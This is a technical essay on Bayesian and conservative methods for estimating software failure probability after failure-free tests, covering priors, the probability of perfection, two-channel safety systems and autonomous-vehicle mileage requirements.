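*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for software that has passed all its tests. They combine random test results with information about how often each input occurs and prior assumptions about the failure probability. Researchers disagree about whether those assumptions should come from a standard prior or from the assessor's knowledge of the system.

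Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) support the uniform prior in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. They found that, of the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. In the running example, the uniform prior reproduces the bound of about 0.001, while Jeffreys's prior gives a bound about a third lower. Agreement with the rule of three will persuade only people who already trust it, and Tuyl and colleagues also showed that just one of the popular non-Bayesian methods leads to the rule.

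They also rejected extending the rule to treat 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of failures in future trials. With the uniform prior, after n passes, the chance of at least k failures in the next n trials is about 1/2^k. The chance of four or more is about 6%, so a 95% limit would have to be 4.

In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) defended the uniform prior for trials with several possible outcomes and found a rival default inadequate when some outcomes have never occurred. But under the uniform prior, the estimated failure rate depends on how many kinds of failure the assessor lists. If an assessor lists ten kinds alongside success and treats all combinations of their probabilities as equally likely, the prior for the total failure probability is Beta(10, 1), and after 3,000 passes the estimate is 10/3,011, or 3.3 × 10^-3. That is about ten times the estimate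 from the same tests when the assessor lists only "pass" and "fail".

Winkler and colleagues object that every symmetric default, like the uniform prior, gives even odds that p is above 0.5. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known rate.

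They suggest a prior with a mean equal to the old rate, 0.15%, and a 95% probability that the new rate is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%. When they kept the prior mean and varied the prior's strength from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, the upper bound changed a lot but never exceeded 0.4%.

This is more sensible than assuming that half of all new agents harm most patients. But with a = 0.042, the fitted curve also gives a probability of about two-thirds that the new agent's reaction rate is below one in a million, which no expert was asked about. When no reactions have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on that part of the curve, so an analyst who fits a beta prior to two judgements should tell the expert what it implies about very small rates and ask whether they agree.

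Risk analysts can use a "constrained noninformative" prior when an engineer can supply an average failure rate but not a whole distribution. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes how this prior maximises entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, while keeping the mean at the supplied average. Nuclear risk assessors use such priors for components with few or no recorded failures.

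For a failure probability, the analyst starts from Jeffreys's prior and requires a mean of m. If m is small, the resulting density is roughly proportional to p^(−1/2) × e^(−p/(2m)), and the posterior mean after n passes is m/(1 + 2mn). With 3,000 passes, a prior mean of 0.01 gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10^-4, almost the same as Jeffreys's prior. A prior mean of 0.0001 gives 6.3 × 10^-5. A prior mean of one in a million gives 9.9 × 10^-7, so the tests barely change the estimate. The method avoids the absurd results of a symmetric prior, but if an engineer's overconfidence makes the prior mean too low, the estimate can be too low as well.

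*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes that the expert only say whether certain borderline priors are plausible, rather than supply a prior. Something like this could work in the running example. Suppose a regulator requires the chance of failure on the next trial to be at most 0.0001. With b = 1, a system with 3,000 passes meets the limit if a is below about 0.3. At a = 0.3, the prior probability that p is below 0.001 is 13%. The assessor could therefore ask the expert whether, before any tests, they would have given at least a 13% chance to p being below 0.001.

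Other analysts keep a whole set of beta priors and report the range of answers. Atwood and Vaurio observe that even a few failures make the conclusions much less sensitive to the prior, which all sides of the dispute can accept.

### Laplace's rule and the law that can't be true

Every beta prior with positive a and b assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so no number of failure-free tests can make that rate probable. This problem arose long before software, when philosophers asked how observations could support a general law with no exceptions, such as "all ravens are black".

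In the 1770s, Laplace used a uniform prior to show that after n successes in a row, the next trial will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). With the same prior, the probability that every trial in a further run succeeds goes to zero as the run gets longer. A law that covers infinitely many cases therefore has probability zero, however many cases have agreed with it.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the attempts to deal with this. In 1847 Augustus De Morgan calculated that if 100 cases have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the rest all agreeing. He called the result "at variance with all our notions" but accepted the mathematics. He thought that people also draw on other knowledge, above all their experience that nature tends to follow uniform laws, and that Laplace's figure is a minimum for someone who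 has only the count.

The philosopher C. D. Broad discussed the problem in 1918. Inspired by his discussion, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys argued in 1921 that a general law must have some prior probability separate from the probability spread over the other values. Statisticians now call this a point mass. With a point mass at p = 0, evidence can raise the probability of a law, and a single exception reduces it to zero.

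Haldane turned the idea into a specific calculation. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit Wrinch and Jeffreys with the idea and Haldane with proposing, in 1932, a prior that mixes a point mass with a smooth curve. In his plant-breeding example, if two genes are on different chromosomes, exactly half of the offspring should show new combinations of the two traits. If they are on the same chromosome, the proportion can be anything from 0 to a half. The primrose he considered has twelve pairs of chromosomes of similar size, so he gave a prior probability of 11/12 (about 92%) to a proportion of exactly 0.5. If 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations, that probability would fall to 2.8%.

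Jeffreys knew of this work, and Etz and Wagenmakers think it may have prompted him to develop his tests of exact hypotheses, which he published from 1935. When asked in 1983 about his main contribution to statistics, he named the idea of putting half the probability on a constant being 0 and spreading the other half over its possible values. Haldane's 1932 paper is best known for the Beta(0, 0) prior, which Jeffreys had derived eight months earlier, and few people remember that it also used a point mass.

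### The posterior probability of perfection

Software engineers call a program "perfect" if it will never fail in its stated conditions of use. Let θ be the prior probability of perfection. If the system is imperfect, let f(p) be the prior density of its failure probability. A perfect system passes n trials with probability 1. An imperfect one passes them with an average probability of

L = ∫ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp.

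By Bayes' theorem, the probability of perfection after n passes is

θ/(θ + (1 − θ)L).

Passing the tests multiplies the odds of perfection by 1/L. If f is uniform, L is 1/(n + 1), so for 3,000 passes and θ = 0.5, the posterior probability of perfection is 3,001/3,002, or 0.9997. If every imperfect system has p = 0.0001, L is 0.741 and the posterior probability is 0.57. The table gives the results for six alternatives, with priors of 50% and 1% on perfection.

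| If the system is imperfect, p is | Chance of 3,000 passes | Perfection, from a 50% prior | Perfection, from a 1% prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 97% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1.0% | 99.0% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 5.0% | 95.3% | 17% |
| Equally likely to fall in each power of ten from 10^-9 to 1 | 59% | 63% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001 | 74% | 57% | 1.3% |
| 0.000001 | 99.7% | 50.1% | 1.0% |

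The test record is the same in every row, but the answers differ because of what the assessor believes about imperfect systems. Under the uniform alternative, 90% of imperfect systems fail more than once in 10 trials, and 99.9% fail more than once in 1,000. Almost any such system would have failed during 3,000 tests, so perfection is the only good explanation of the record. A system with p = 0.0001 would pass all 3,000 tests about three times in four, so passing does little to distinguish it from a perfect system.

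Spreading the alternative around 0.0001 makes little difference. In a formula from Wagenmakers and colleagues, the likelihood ratio in favour of perfection is 1 + n/b when a = 1. If b = 9,999, the mean of the alternative is 0.0001 and the ratio after 3,000 passes is 1.3, which again leads to 57%. Tests strongly support perfection only when there are many times more of them than the typical number of uses between an imperfect system's failures. To go from 50% to 95%, an assessor needs about 29,000 passes if the alternative is p = 0.0001, and 2.9 million if it is p = 0.000001.

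The uniform alternative is hard to defend for most safety-critical software. Developers have usually debugged and reviewed the program before the final tests, which removes the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults are mostly ones that reviewers didn't notice and ordinary use didn't trigger, like the Therac-25 bug that appeared only when somebody typed quickly. A faulty program is therefore likely to have a small p. An assessor who can't justify any particular alternative can look for the worst one, as conservative Bayesian inference does.

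Some researchers hoped to do without a prior. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) presents a theory that gives the number of tests needed to guarantee that a program is correct with a given probability, without assuming anything about how likely faults are. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) replies to this line of work that such a probability is only a confidence level. Like the 95% bound, it does not account for how common faulty programs were before testing.

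### What perfection is worth over a long life

Bertolino and Strigini show that the practical difference between p = 0 and p = 10^-9 depends on how many times the system will have to work. A perfect system never fails, so the probability of a failure-free life is at least the probability that the system is perfect, however many times it is used. If the system is imperfect, its probability of a failure-free life falls towards zero as the number of uses grows.

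A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years has to work 60 times. Even if its probability of failure per demand is 0.001, it has a 94% chance of never failing. A fleet of 400 airliners, each making 300 flights a year, will complete 3.6 million flights in 30 years. With a failure probability of 10^-7 per flight, the chance of no failure is 70%. A million cars, each making 300 trips a year, will make three billion trips in ten years, and even a failure probability of 10^-9 per trip gives only a 5% chance of no failure. For the aircraft and the cars, an assessor who could justify a 90% probability of perfection would have a stronger case than any feasible test of the failure rate could provide.

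In the running example, if p is 0.0001, the chance that the next 30,000 trials all pass is 5%. If the assessor instead puts half the prior probability on perfection and half on p = 0.0001, the chance after 3,000 passes is 60%. Most of that increase comes from the prior, because the tests raised the probability of perfection only from 50% to 57%.

A smooth prior with a very small a has nearly the same effect as a prior with weight on zero, although it puts no explicit weight there. With Beta(0.01, 1) and 3,000 passes, the chance that the next billion trials all pass is about 88%. An assessor who would hesitate to claim an 88% probability that the failure rate is zero should also hesitate to use this prior.

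### When engineers believe a program is perfect

Nobody thinks that a word processor or a large telephone exchange has no bugs, but Bertolino and Strigini describe two situations in which a probability of perfection above 90% could be plausible. In the first, the program does a very simple job, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold and sending a yes-or-no signal. It has few lines of code and few branches, and it has been checked extensively. In the second, the claim covers only particular kinds of failure that the developers have ruled out by formal mathematical proof. They might prove, for instance, that two parts of the program can never end up waiting for each other forever.

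A proof can't guarantee that a program will never fail, because it is about a mathematical description of the program. The description can omit something that the physical machine does, and the specification can be wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) therefore distinguishes a correct program, which meets its written requirements, from a perfect one, which never produces a critical failure in use, whatever the requirements were.

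The best evidence for a probability of perfection would be a record of how many similar programs the same company had built with the same methods, and how many of them turned out to have no dangerous faults. Bertolino and Strigini see no difficulty in principle with drawing conclusions from such figures, but in 1998 they found that almost nobody collected them. They concluded that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to justify, except perhaps for extremely simple programs.

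They also recommend realistic testing for programs whose developers claim perfection, because a program that isn't perfect may be very unreliable. The first Space Shuttle software had a bug that caused a synchronisation error in more than one in a hundred start-ups. The Ariane 5 fault was certain to destroy the rocket. An assessor could represent this danger with another point mass, at p = 1, which one successful test would remove.

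### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

The probability of perfection is most useful when a system has a backup. In the early 1990s Bev Littlewood helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, and the assessors required a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either could shut the reactor down, so an accident required both to fail on the same demand.

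Multiplying the two failure probabilities would be a mistake, because some demands are harder than others. If the primary channel, A, fails on a demand, that demand is probably difficult, so the secondary channel, B, is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply A's failure probability by the probability that B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault doesn't vary between demands, so if the assessor already knows the probability that B is imperfect, A's failure on a particular demand gives no reason to change it.

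Write p_A for the probability that A fails on a random demand and q_B for the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × q_B.

If p_A is 0.001 and q_B is 0.01, the bound is 10^-5. A modest claim about B's perfection makes the bound a hundred times lower than p_A, and the assessor doesn't have to work out how B's failures relate to A's.

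In practice the assessor doesn't know p_A or q_B, and evidence about one can affect beliefs about the other. A failure of A in testing might suggest that the engineers misunderstood the plant, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by assigning a probability C to faults common to both channels and assuming that the system always fails if such a fault exists. The total probability of system failure is then C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for p_A and q_B if there is no common fault.

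They suggest 10^-5 for C, based on the limits that British assessors place on claims about any system. With the figures above, the total is about 2 × 10^-5. If stronger evidence brought P_A and P_B down to 10^-4 each, their product would be 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5. Doubt about what the channels share limits how low the total can go, just as doubt about the safety argument did in *Probing the Improbable*.

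Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, developed another way to handle the assessor's uncertainty that doesn't require beliefs about the two channels to be independent. They multiply the claims and add the doubts, so an assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10^-4 and 90% sure that q_B is below 10^-4 can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8.

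All of this depends on q_B, and there is little experience in estimating it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible for well-verified software, but say they have little idea what values assessors would reach in practice. They also expect regulators to be sceptical of any claim to certainty. A single failure of B in its final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and in their view the developers must then replace the whole channel.

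In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) points out that under the pessimistic assumption, where an imperfect B fails whenever A does, B's failure probability is either exactly 0 or at least as high as A's. If p_A = 0.001, the prior gives no probability to values strictly between 0 and 0.001. Popov thinks an assessor would find such a prior hard to defend, and the excluded range contains the values one would most expect if a simple, carefully checked program still had a fault.

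Excluding these values causes problems as soon as a channel fails in testing. Suppose A fails on one test and B handles it properly. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so B must be perfect. One failure of the main software has then made the assessor certain that the whole system can never fail. Popov calls such results counterintuitive, and they show that an assumption that is cautious in one calculation can be far too optimistic in another.

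He also warns against recording only whether the whole system passed. If B fails ten tests and A handles all ten, the system has a clean record, and an assessor who looks only at that record will become more confident that B is perfect. Recording each channel separately would reveal B's failures and reduce the probability that B is perfect to zero.

These objections don't affect the original bound when neither channel has failed. In that case, the assumption can only make the estimate more pessimistic, and Popov proves that the estimate remains conservative after any number of tests that both channels pass. The objections apply when assessors reuse the assumption as a prior and then update on records that contain failures.

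The argument also works without an exact zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one, whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If B has a 99% chance of a failure probability no higher than 10^-9, the bound for p_A = 0.001 rises from 10^-5 to at most 10^-5 + 10^-9. The assessor still has to justify the 99%, and 3,000 failure-free tests alone can't do that.

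## Bound the answer when only part of the prior can be justified

Few assessors can justify a whole prior distribution. Experience with similar projects might support the statement "I am 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001", but infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and they can give very different answers after a record with no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor commits only to beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst resulting answer.

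### From an informal habit to a procedure

The idea grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B. The original requirement for its main protection software was a failure probability of at most 10^-4 per demand, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 10^-3 would be enough. At one stage people seemed to be arguing that, because they were reasonably confident of 10^-4, they could claim the weaker 10^-3 and treat it as true in the rest of the safety calculations. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines whether such reasoning can ever be justified.

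If an assessor has doubt x, before any testing, about the claim that p is at most y, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief puts weight 1 − x on p = y and weight x on p = 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. With y = 10^-4, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of the claim to get that chance down to 10^-3.

Passing tests greatly lowers the worst-case chance of failure. An assessor who is 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001 has to allow for a 20% chance of failure on the first trial, because the system might always fail. A single pass rules that out, and after 3,000 passes the worst-case chance of failure on the next trial is 0.00013.

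Before looking for the worst case, the assessor has to choose which beliefs to state and which claim to test. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) list the usual options in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The beliefs can include an upper limit on the average value of p, a level of confidence that p is below some bound, or a probability of perfection. The claim can be about the next trial, a bound on p, a run of future trials or perfection itself. They think "at least 80% sure that p is below 0.001" is much easier to argue for than one exact beta distribution.

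### Why the worst prior is a handful of points

Almost all of the infinitely many possible priors can be left out of the search. The earlier assessor, for example, began with even odds between p = 0.0001 and p = 0.001. Under that prior, the system had a 39.5% chance of passing 3,000 trials and, after passing them, a 70% chance of passing 3,000 more.

If we replace the two values with a single one, p = 0.00031, the chance of passing the first 3,000 trials is still 39.5%. The chance of passing the next 3,000 is also 39.5%, because a clean record can't change our estimate when only one value is possible. With two possible values, a clean record makes the lower one more probable, which raises the chance of passing the next 3,000.

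The same holds for any part of a prior that is spread over several values. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that merging that part into one point with the same chance of producing the clean record never raises the predicted chance of surviving future trials. Bishop and his co-authors had already proved a similar result for failure on the next trial. If an assessor states the probability that p lies in each of a few ranges, the worst prior therefore needs only one point per range, and only the positions of those points remain to be found.

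Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out where the prior weight in each range must sit to give the least confidence that the next m trials will all pass. After a clean record, one value of p reduces that confidence most. It is low enough that the system had a fair chance of passing the tests, and high enough that a later failure is a real danger. In the worst case, the weight in each range sits as close to that value as the range allows. Salako and Muhammad also solved the harder case in which the record contains failures.

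The assessor's beliefs are the stated probabilities. The points are used only to find the worst answer consistent with those probabilities, so nobody needs to believe that p is exactly 0.00031.

### A worked confidence bound

Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001, and a regulator wants to know how sure they can be, after 3,000 clean trials, that p is at most 0.001. Confidence in that claim is lowest if the whole 80% sits at 0.0001, the value in its range least likely to produce a clean record, and the other 20% sits just above 0.001, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be.

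The assessor now has to update between only two values, with prior odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio for 0.0001 against 0.001 is 14.9, as before, so the posterior odds are about 60 to 1. The assessor can be at least 98% sure that p is at most 0.001, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

The next table keeps the 80% and the 3,000 trials but changes the bound in the prior belief.

| The assessor is 80% sure that p is at most | Worst-case confidence that p is at most 0.001 |
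| --- | --- |
| 0 (perfection) | 98.8% |
| 0.0001 | 98.4% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 80% |
| 0.002 | 0% |

If the prior belief and the claim use the same bound, the assessor learns nothing from testing in the worst case. 80% of the prior probability can be at exactly 0.001 and the other 20% just above it, and testing can't distinguish those two values. If the prior bound is looser than the claim, all of the probability can be above 0.001, so the worst-case confidence in the claim is zero.

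More testing doesn't help in either situation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of self-driving cars, defends this result as a strength of the method, because the stated beliefs give no reason to trust a tighter bound. An assessor who has such a reason can add it as another belief.

When the prior bound is well below the claimed bound, CBI can need fewer tests than the rule of three. An assessor who starts 80% confident that p is below 0.0001 needs 1,731 passes to reach 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, whereas the rule of three requires about 3,000. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 5,710. The two 95% figures mean different things, because only the CBI figure is a probability that p is below the bound.

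### Surviving as many trials again

An operator may care less about a bound on p than about whether the system will get through its next 3,000 uses. Suppose the only belief the assessor can justify is a probability of perfection, P0. By Strigini and Povyakalo's result, the rest of the weight can go on a single value of p. Let z be the chance that a system with that value passes 3,000 trials. Its chance of passing 6,000 is z^2, so after 3,000 passes the chance of passing 3,000 more is

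(P0 + (1 − P0)z^2) / (P0 + (1 − P0)z).

If z is close to 1, the imperfect system almost never fails. If z is close to 0, it would almost certainly have failed already. The danger is greatest in between. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

(1 − P0)z^2 + 2P0z − P0 = 0,

whose positive solution is z = √P0/(1 + √P0). Putting this back into the first formula gives a worst-case chance of

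2√P0/(1 + √P0).

| Prior probability of perfection | Most damaging value of p if the system is imperfect | Worst-case chance that the next 3,000 trials all pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | close to 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0008 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.00048 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.00029 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.00024 | 97% |

The percentages would be the same for 300 past and 300 future trials, or for three million of each. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a car maker that starts with a 50% probability that a safety system has no dangerous faults. If the whole fleet then runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is over 80%. If the starting probability is 90%, that chance is over 95%.

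The uniform prior gives one half for the same forecast, even though it assigns no probability to perfection. Under CBI, an assessor needs a P0 of one in nine to guarantee one half. If the assessor states nothing about the prior, the worst case is zero, because the prior could be concentrated near p = 1. The clean record is very improbable under such a prior, but Bayes' theorem can shift probability only to values of p that the prior allows.

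The forecast falls toward P0 as the future run gets longer. With P0 at 50%, the worst-case chance that the next 30,000 trials all pass is 60%. This minimum occurs at p = 0.000097, so the earlier example, which put half the weight on perfection and half on p = 0.0001, was almost exactly the worst case. The forecast is much better for short runs. With a P0 of 90% and 1,000 clean tests, a protection system that will face 100 demands in its life has at least a 99.6% chance of handling them all.

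A prior that looks pessimistic can still give a much lower chance of failure than the worst case. Suppose P0 is 50% and the assessor treats every p as equally likely if the system is imperfect. This prior looks pessimistic because an imperfect system would fail half the time on average. After 3,000 passes, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 is one in 6,000 under this prior and one in six in the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo call the uniform prior's apparent caution deceptive.

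An assessor may be unable to claim that a product is perfect, since even one with a long record of failure-free use might have a very rare fault. The assessor can then assign the 50% to a tiny failure probability instead of zero. If that probability is one in a million, the 83% falls only to 82.6%.

### Perfection itself stays in doubt

A clean record improves the forecast in these examples, but in the worst case it doesn't raise the probability of perfection. The imperfect systems could all have a p so small that they pass 3,000 trials as reliably as a perfect one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of perfection stays at P0. This doesn't ruin the survival forecast, because systems that almost never fail will probably pass the next 3,000 trials too.

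Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, looked for extra beliefs that would help. Suppose an assessor gives perfection a 50% probability and is 99% sure that p is below 0.001. After 1,000 passed tests, the worst-case probability of perfection is 50.3%. After 100,000 it is 50.5%, and it never gets higher, because the tests can only eliminate the 1% of probability above 0.001.

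If the assessor rules out every p between 0 and 0.001, the answer returns to the earlier figure of 95% after 3,000 passes from a 50% start. But this assumes that the system is either perfect or fairly bad, which the authors don't consider reasonable.

They next tried removing priors that they thought no sensible assessor would hold. An assessor might well give a 50% chance to p = 0, but would rarely have grounds for a 20% chance that p is exactly 0.1234. They therefore considered only smooth curves for imperfect systems, using beta distributions as an illustration. This restriction alone barely helped, because it still allowed beta curves with a tiny a.

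When they also required both a and b to be at least 1, passing tests did raise the worst-case probability of perfection. From the same starting beliefs, it rose to 56% after 1,000 passes, 78% after 10,000 and 96% after 100,000. The researchers found these figures by numerical search, and said they hadn't proved that it had found the true worst case.

They imposed the restriction because they thought U-shaped curves, with infinite peaks at both p = 0 and p = 1, don't represent reasonable beliefs. But it would also exclude Jeffreys's prior and the prior that Winkler and colleagues fitted to expert judgements about the X-ray contrast agent, which had a = 0.042 and no peak at 1. Zhao and colleagues accept that a regulator might reject the beta family as too restrictive. They insist that the assessor agree to any such exclusions before seeing the test results, since dropping priors afterwards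 because their conclusions are inconvenient would defeat the purpose.

In Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument, assessors therefore can't rely on failure-free tests of the backup to reduce the probability that it is imperfect. They have to base that probability mainly on evidence about the backup's design and verification.

### A prior that is cautious for one claim can be reckless for another

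The assessor who was 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001 has a worst-case failure probability of 0.00013 on the next trial. The prior behind that figure has 80% of its weight at 0.0001 and 20% at 0.00046. Reusing that prior would make the assessor 100% sure that p is at most 0.001, because both points are below 0.001. The correct worst-case confidence is 98.4%.

Similarly, the prior behind the 83% survival forecast gives a 71% posterior probability of perfection, although the true worst case is 50%. The assessor has to repeat the search for every new claim. Salako and Muhammad call CBI's conservatism relative, because it also depends on the observations, the stated beliefs and the statistical model.

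Intuition is a poor guide to which assumptions are cautious. Littlewood and colleagues considered a new program that is certain to be at least as reliable as the one it replaces. Using the old program's distribution for p as the new program's prior can give optimistic forecasts after testing, even though it seems safe. Suppose the old program's distribution put some probability on p = 0.5. A few passed tests would rule that value out. If the improvement moved that probability to p = 0.0005, the new program would be better, but far more of that probability would remain after the same tests.

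Restarting the count after a repair can be optimistic too. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance that the next 46 will pass. If the system fails on trial 100, the developers might fix the fault and start again, for a total of 4,702 trials. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, in which the more cautious course is to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing, which raises the total to 9,229.

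### Self-driving cars

The RAND Corporation studied how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. By about 2020, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered only a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

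*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies CBI to the same question. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

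The calculation is the same as for the 3,000 tests. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the miles need to provide a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The CBI requirement is lower than RAND's when prior confidence is above roughly 50% and higher when it is below that.

The 90% confidence itself needs justification. The 2019 paper suggests it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, if engineers can verify them by conventional methods and they don't depend on machine learning. The longer 2020 study by Zhao and colleagues says that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

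A single death would raise the 90% assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion under the researchers' formula. To handle fatalities, the assessor also has to state the lowest possible rate, and for this figure the researchers chose 10^-15 per mile, arguing that a tyre or engine can always fail. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at 10^-15, where the chance of a death in that distance would be roughly one in a million. With a lowest rate of 10^-12, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. Few people could say which of these two rates is right, but the choice changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles.

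The software in these cars also changes while they are being driven. Suppose an old version has covered 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start.

This happens because the worst prior gives a 20% chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is only as safe as a human. The old version's failure-free miles fit that possibility very well, which makes it more probable. The paper argues that ignoring the old record would be unwise. It also argues that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety and a weaker one about how the new version compares with it.

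By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At Waymo's reported rate of more than 4 million miles a week, the total would have passed RAND's 275 million about a week later. RAND's calculation also requires that nobody died and that the system and driving conditions stayed the same throughout. Human drivers at the 2013 fatality rate would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, but that rate is a national average, and Waymo operates only in particular cities.

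According to Waymo figures quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), its cars drove more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Including serious injuries gives the comparison many more events than counting only deaths, but a large fall in serious injuries doesn't establish how far the death rate has fallen.

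### What the caution costs

Salako and Muhammad measured how many more clean trials are needed when the assessor doesn't assume a full prior. They took the uniform prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of p, with boundaries at 10^-6 and 10^-4. With the full prior, it took 4,602 clean trials to reach a 99% chance of passing the next 46. With only the three probabilities, it took 46,861, about ten times as many. As the assessor divides the prior into narrower ranges, the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

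Strigini and Povyakalo concede that the pessimism can make a prediction useless. They accept a detailed prior if there are strong reasons for it, but think the worst case is still worth calculating because it shows how much the forecast depends on those details. A regulator could use it to check how much a developer's claim depends on the details of its prior.

The worst-case chance of failure can be much lower if the assessor can also justify some belief that p is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues considered an assessor who is 99% sure that p is at most 0.0005. After 1,000 passes, the worst-case chance of failure on the next trial is 0.000504, and more testing can never bring it below 0.0005. If 50 of those 99 percentage points are belief that p is zero, the worst-case chance after 1,000 passes is 0.000189. If 90 are, it is 0.000032. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable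 saying that a simple design might be completely right than estimating the chance that a complicated one has an extremely small p.

Another objection is that a single failure invalidates the argument. If the assessor has stated only a probability of perfection, a failure reduces that probability to zero, and the remaining probability can lie arbitrarily close to p = 1, so the worst-case chance of surviving any future run is zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. Engineers who had believed a product to be free of dangerous faults would normally take it out of service after a failure and either fix it or show that the fault was tolerable, so they would need a new argument anyway. An assessor who wants the forecast to remain useful after a failure has to state in advance how probable it is that an imperfect system has a low p.

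The inputs are harder to defend. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the necessary evidence about development methods isn't widely available, and suggest that companies with good internal records could use the approach first. The proofs assume that the trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly affect the results. Even the 80% in the running example may be too exact, since an assessor who can't draw a whole curve may not be able to choose between 75% and 85% either. Salako and Muhammad suggest allowing an interval for each stated probability.

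## Replace one prior with a set of priors

An assessor who says only that a probability lies between 75% and 85% is already using a set of priors. CBI finds the worst answer that any prior in such a set gives to a particular question. In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley used the whole set to describe what a person believes, and looked for a set that would suit someone who knows almost nothing about the system. In the running example, his approach gives the chance that the next trial fails a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of either 1 in 3,001 or 1 in 1,501, depending on a number the assessor has to choose.

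### Lower and upper probability

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Coolen (2011) explains in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk* that Walley interpreted them as betting prices. If a ticket pays £1 when the next trial fails, the lower probability is the most, in pounds, that the assessor would pay for it, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for.

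Ordinary Bayesian theory requires a single price at which the assessor would either buy or sell a gamble. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon defend using two prices, a lower one for buying and a higher one for selling. They argue that a person with little information may have no real preference at prices in between, so any single price would be arbitrary.

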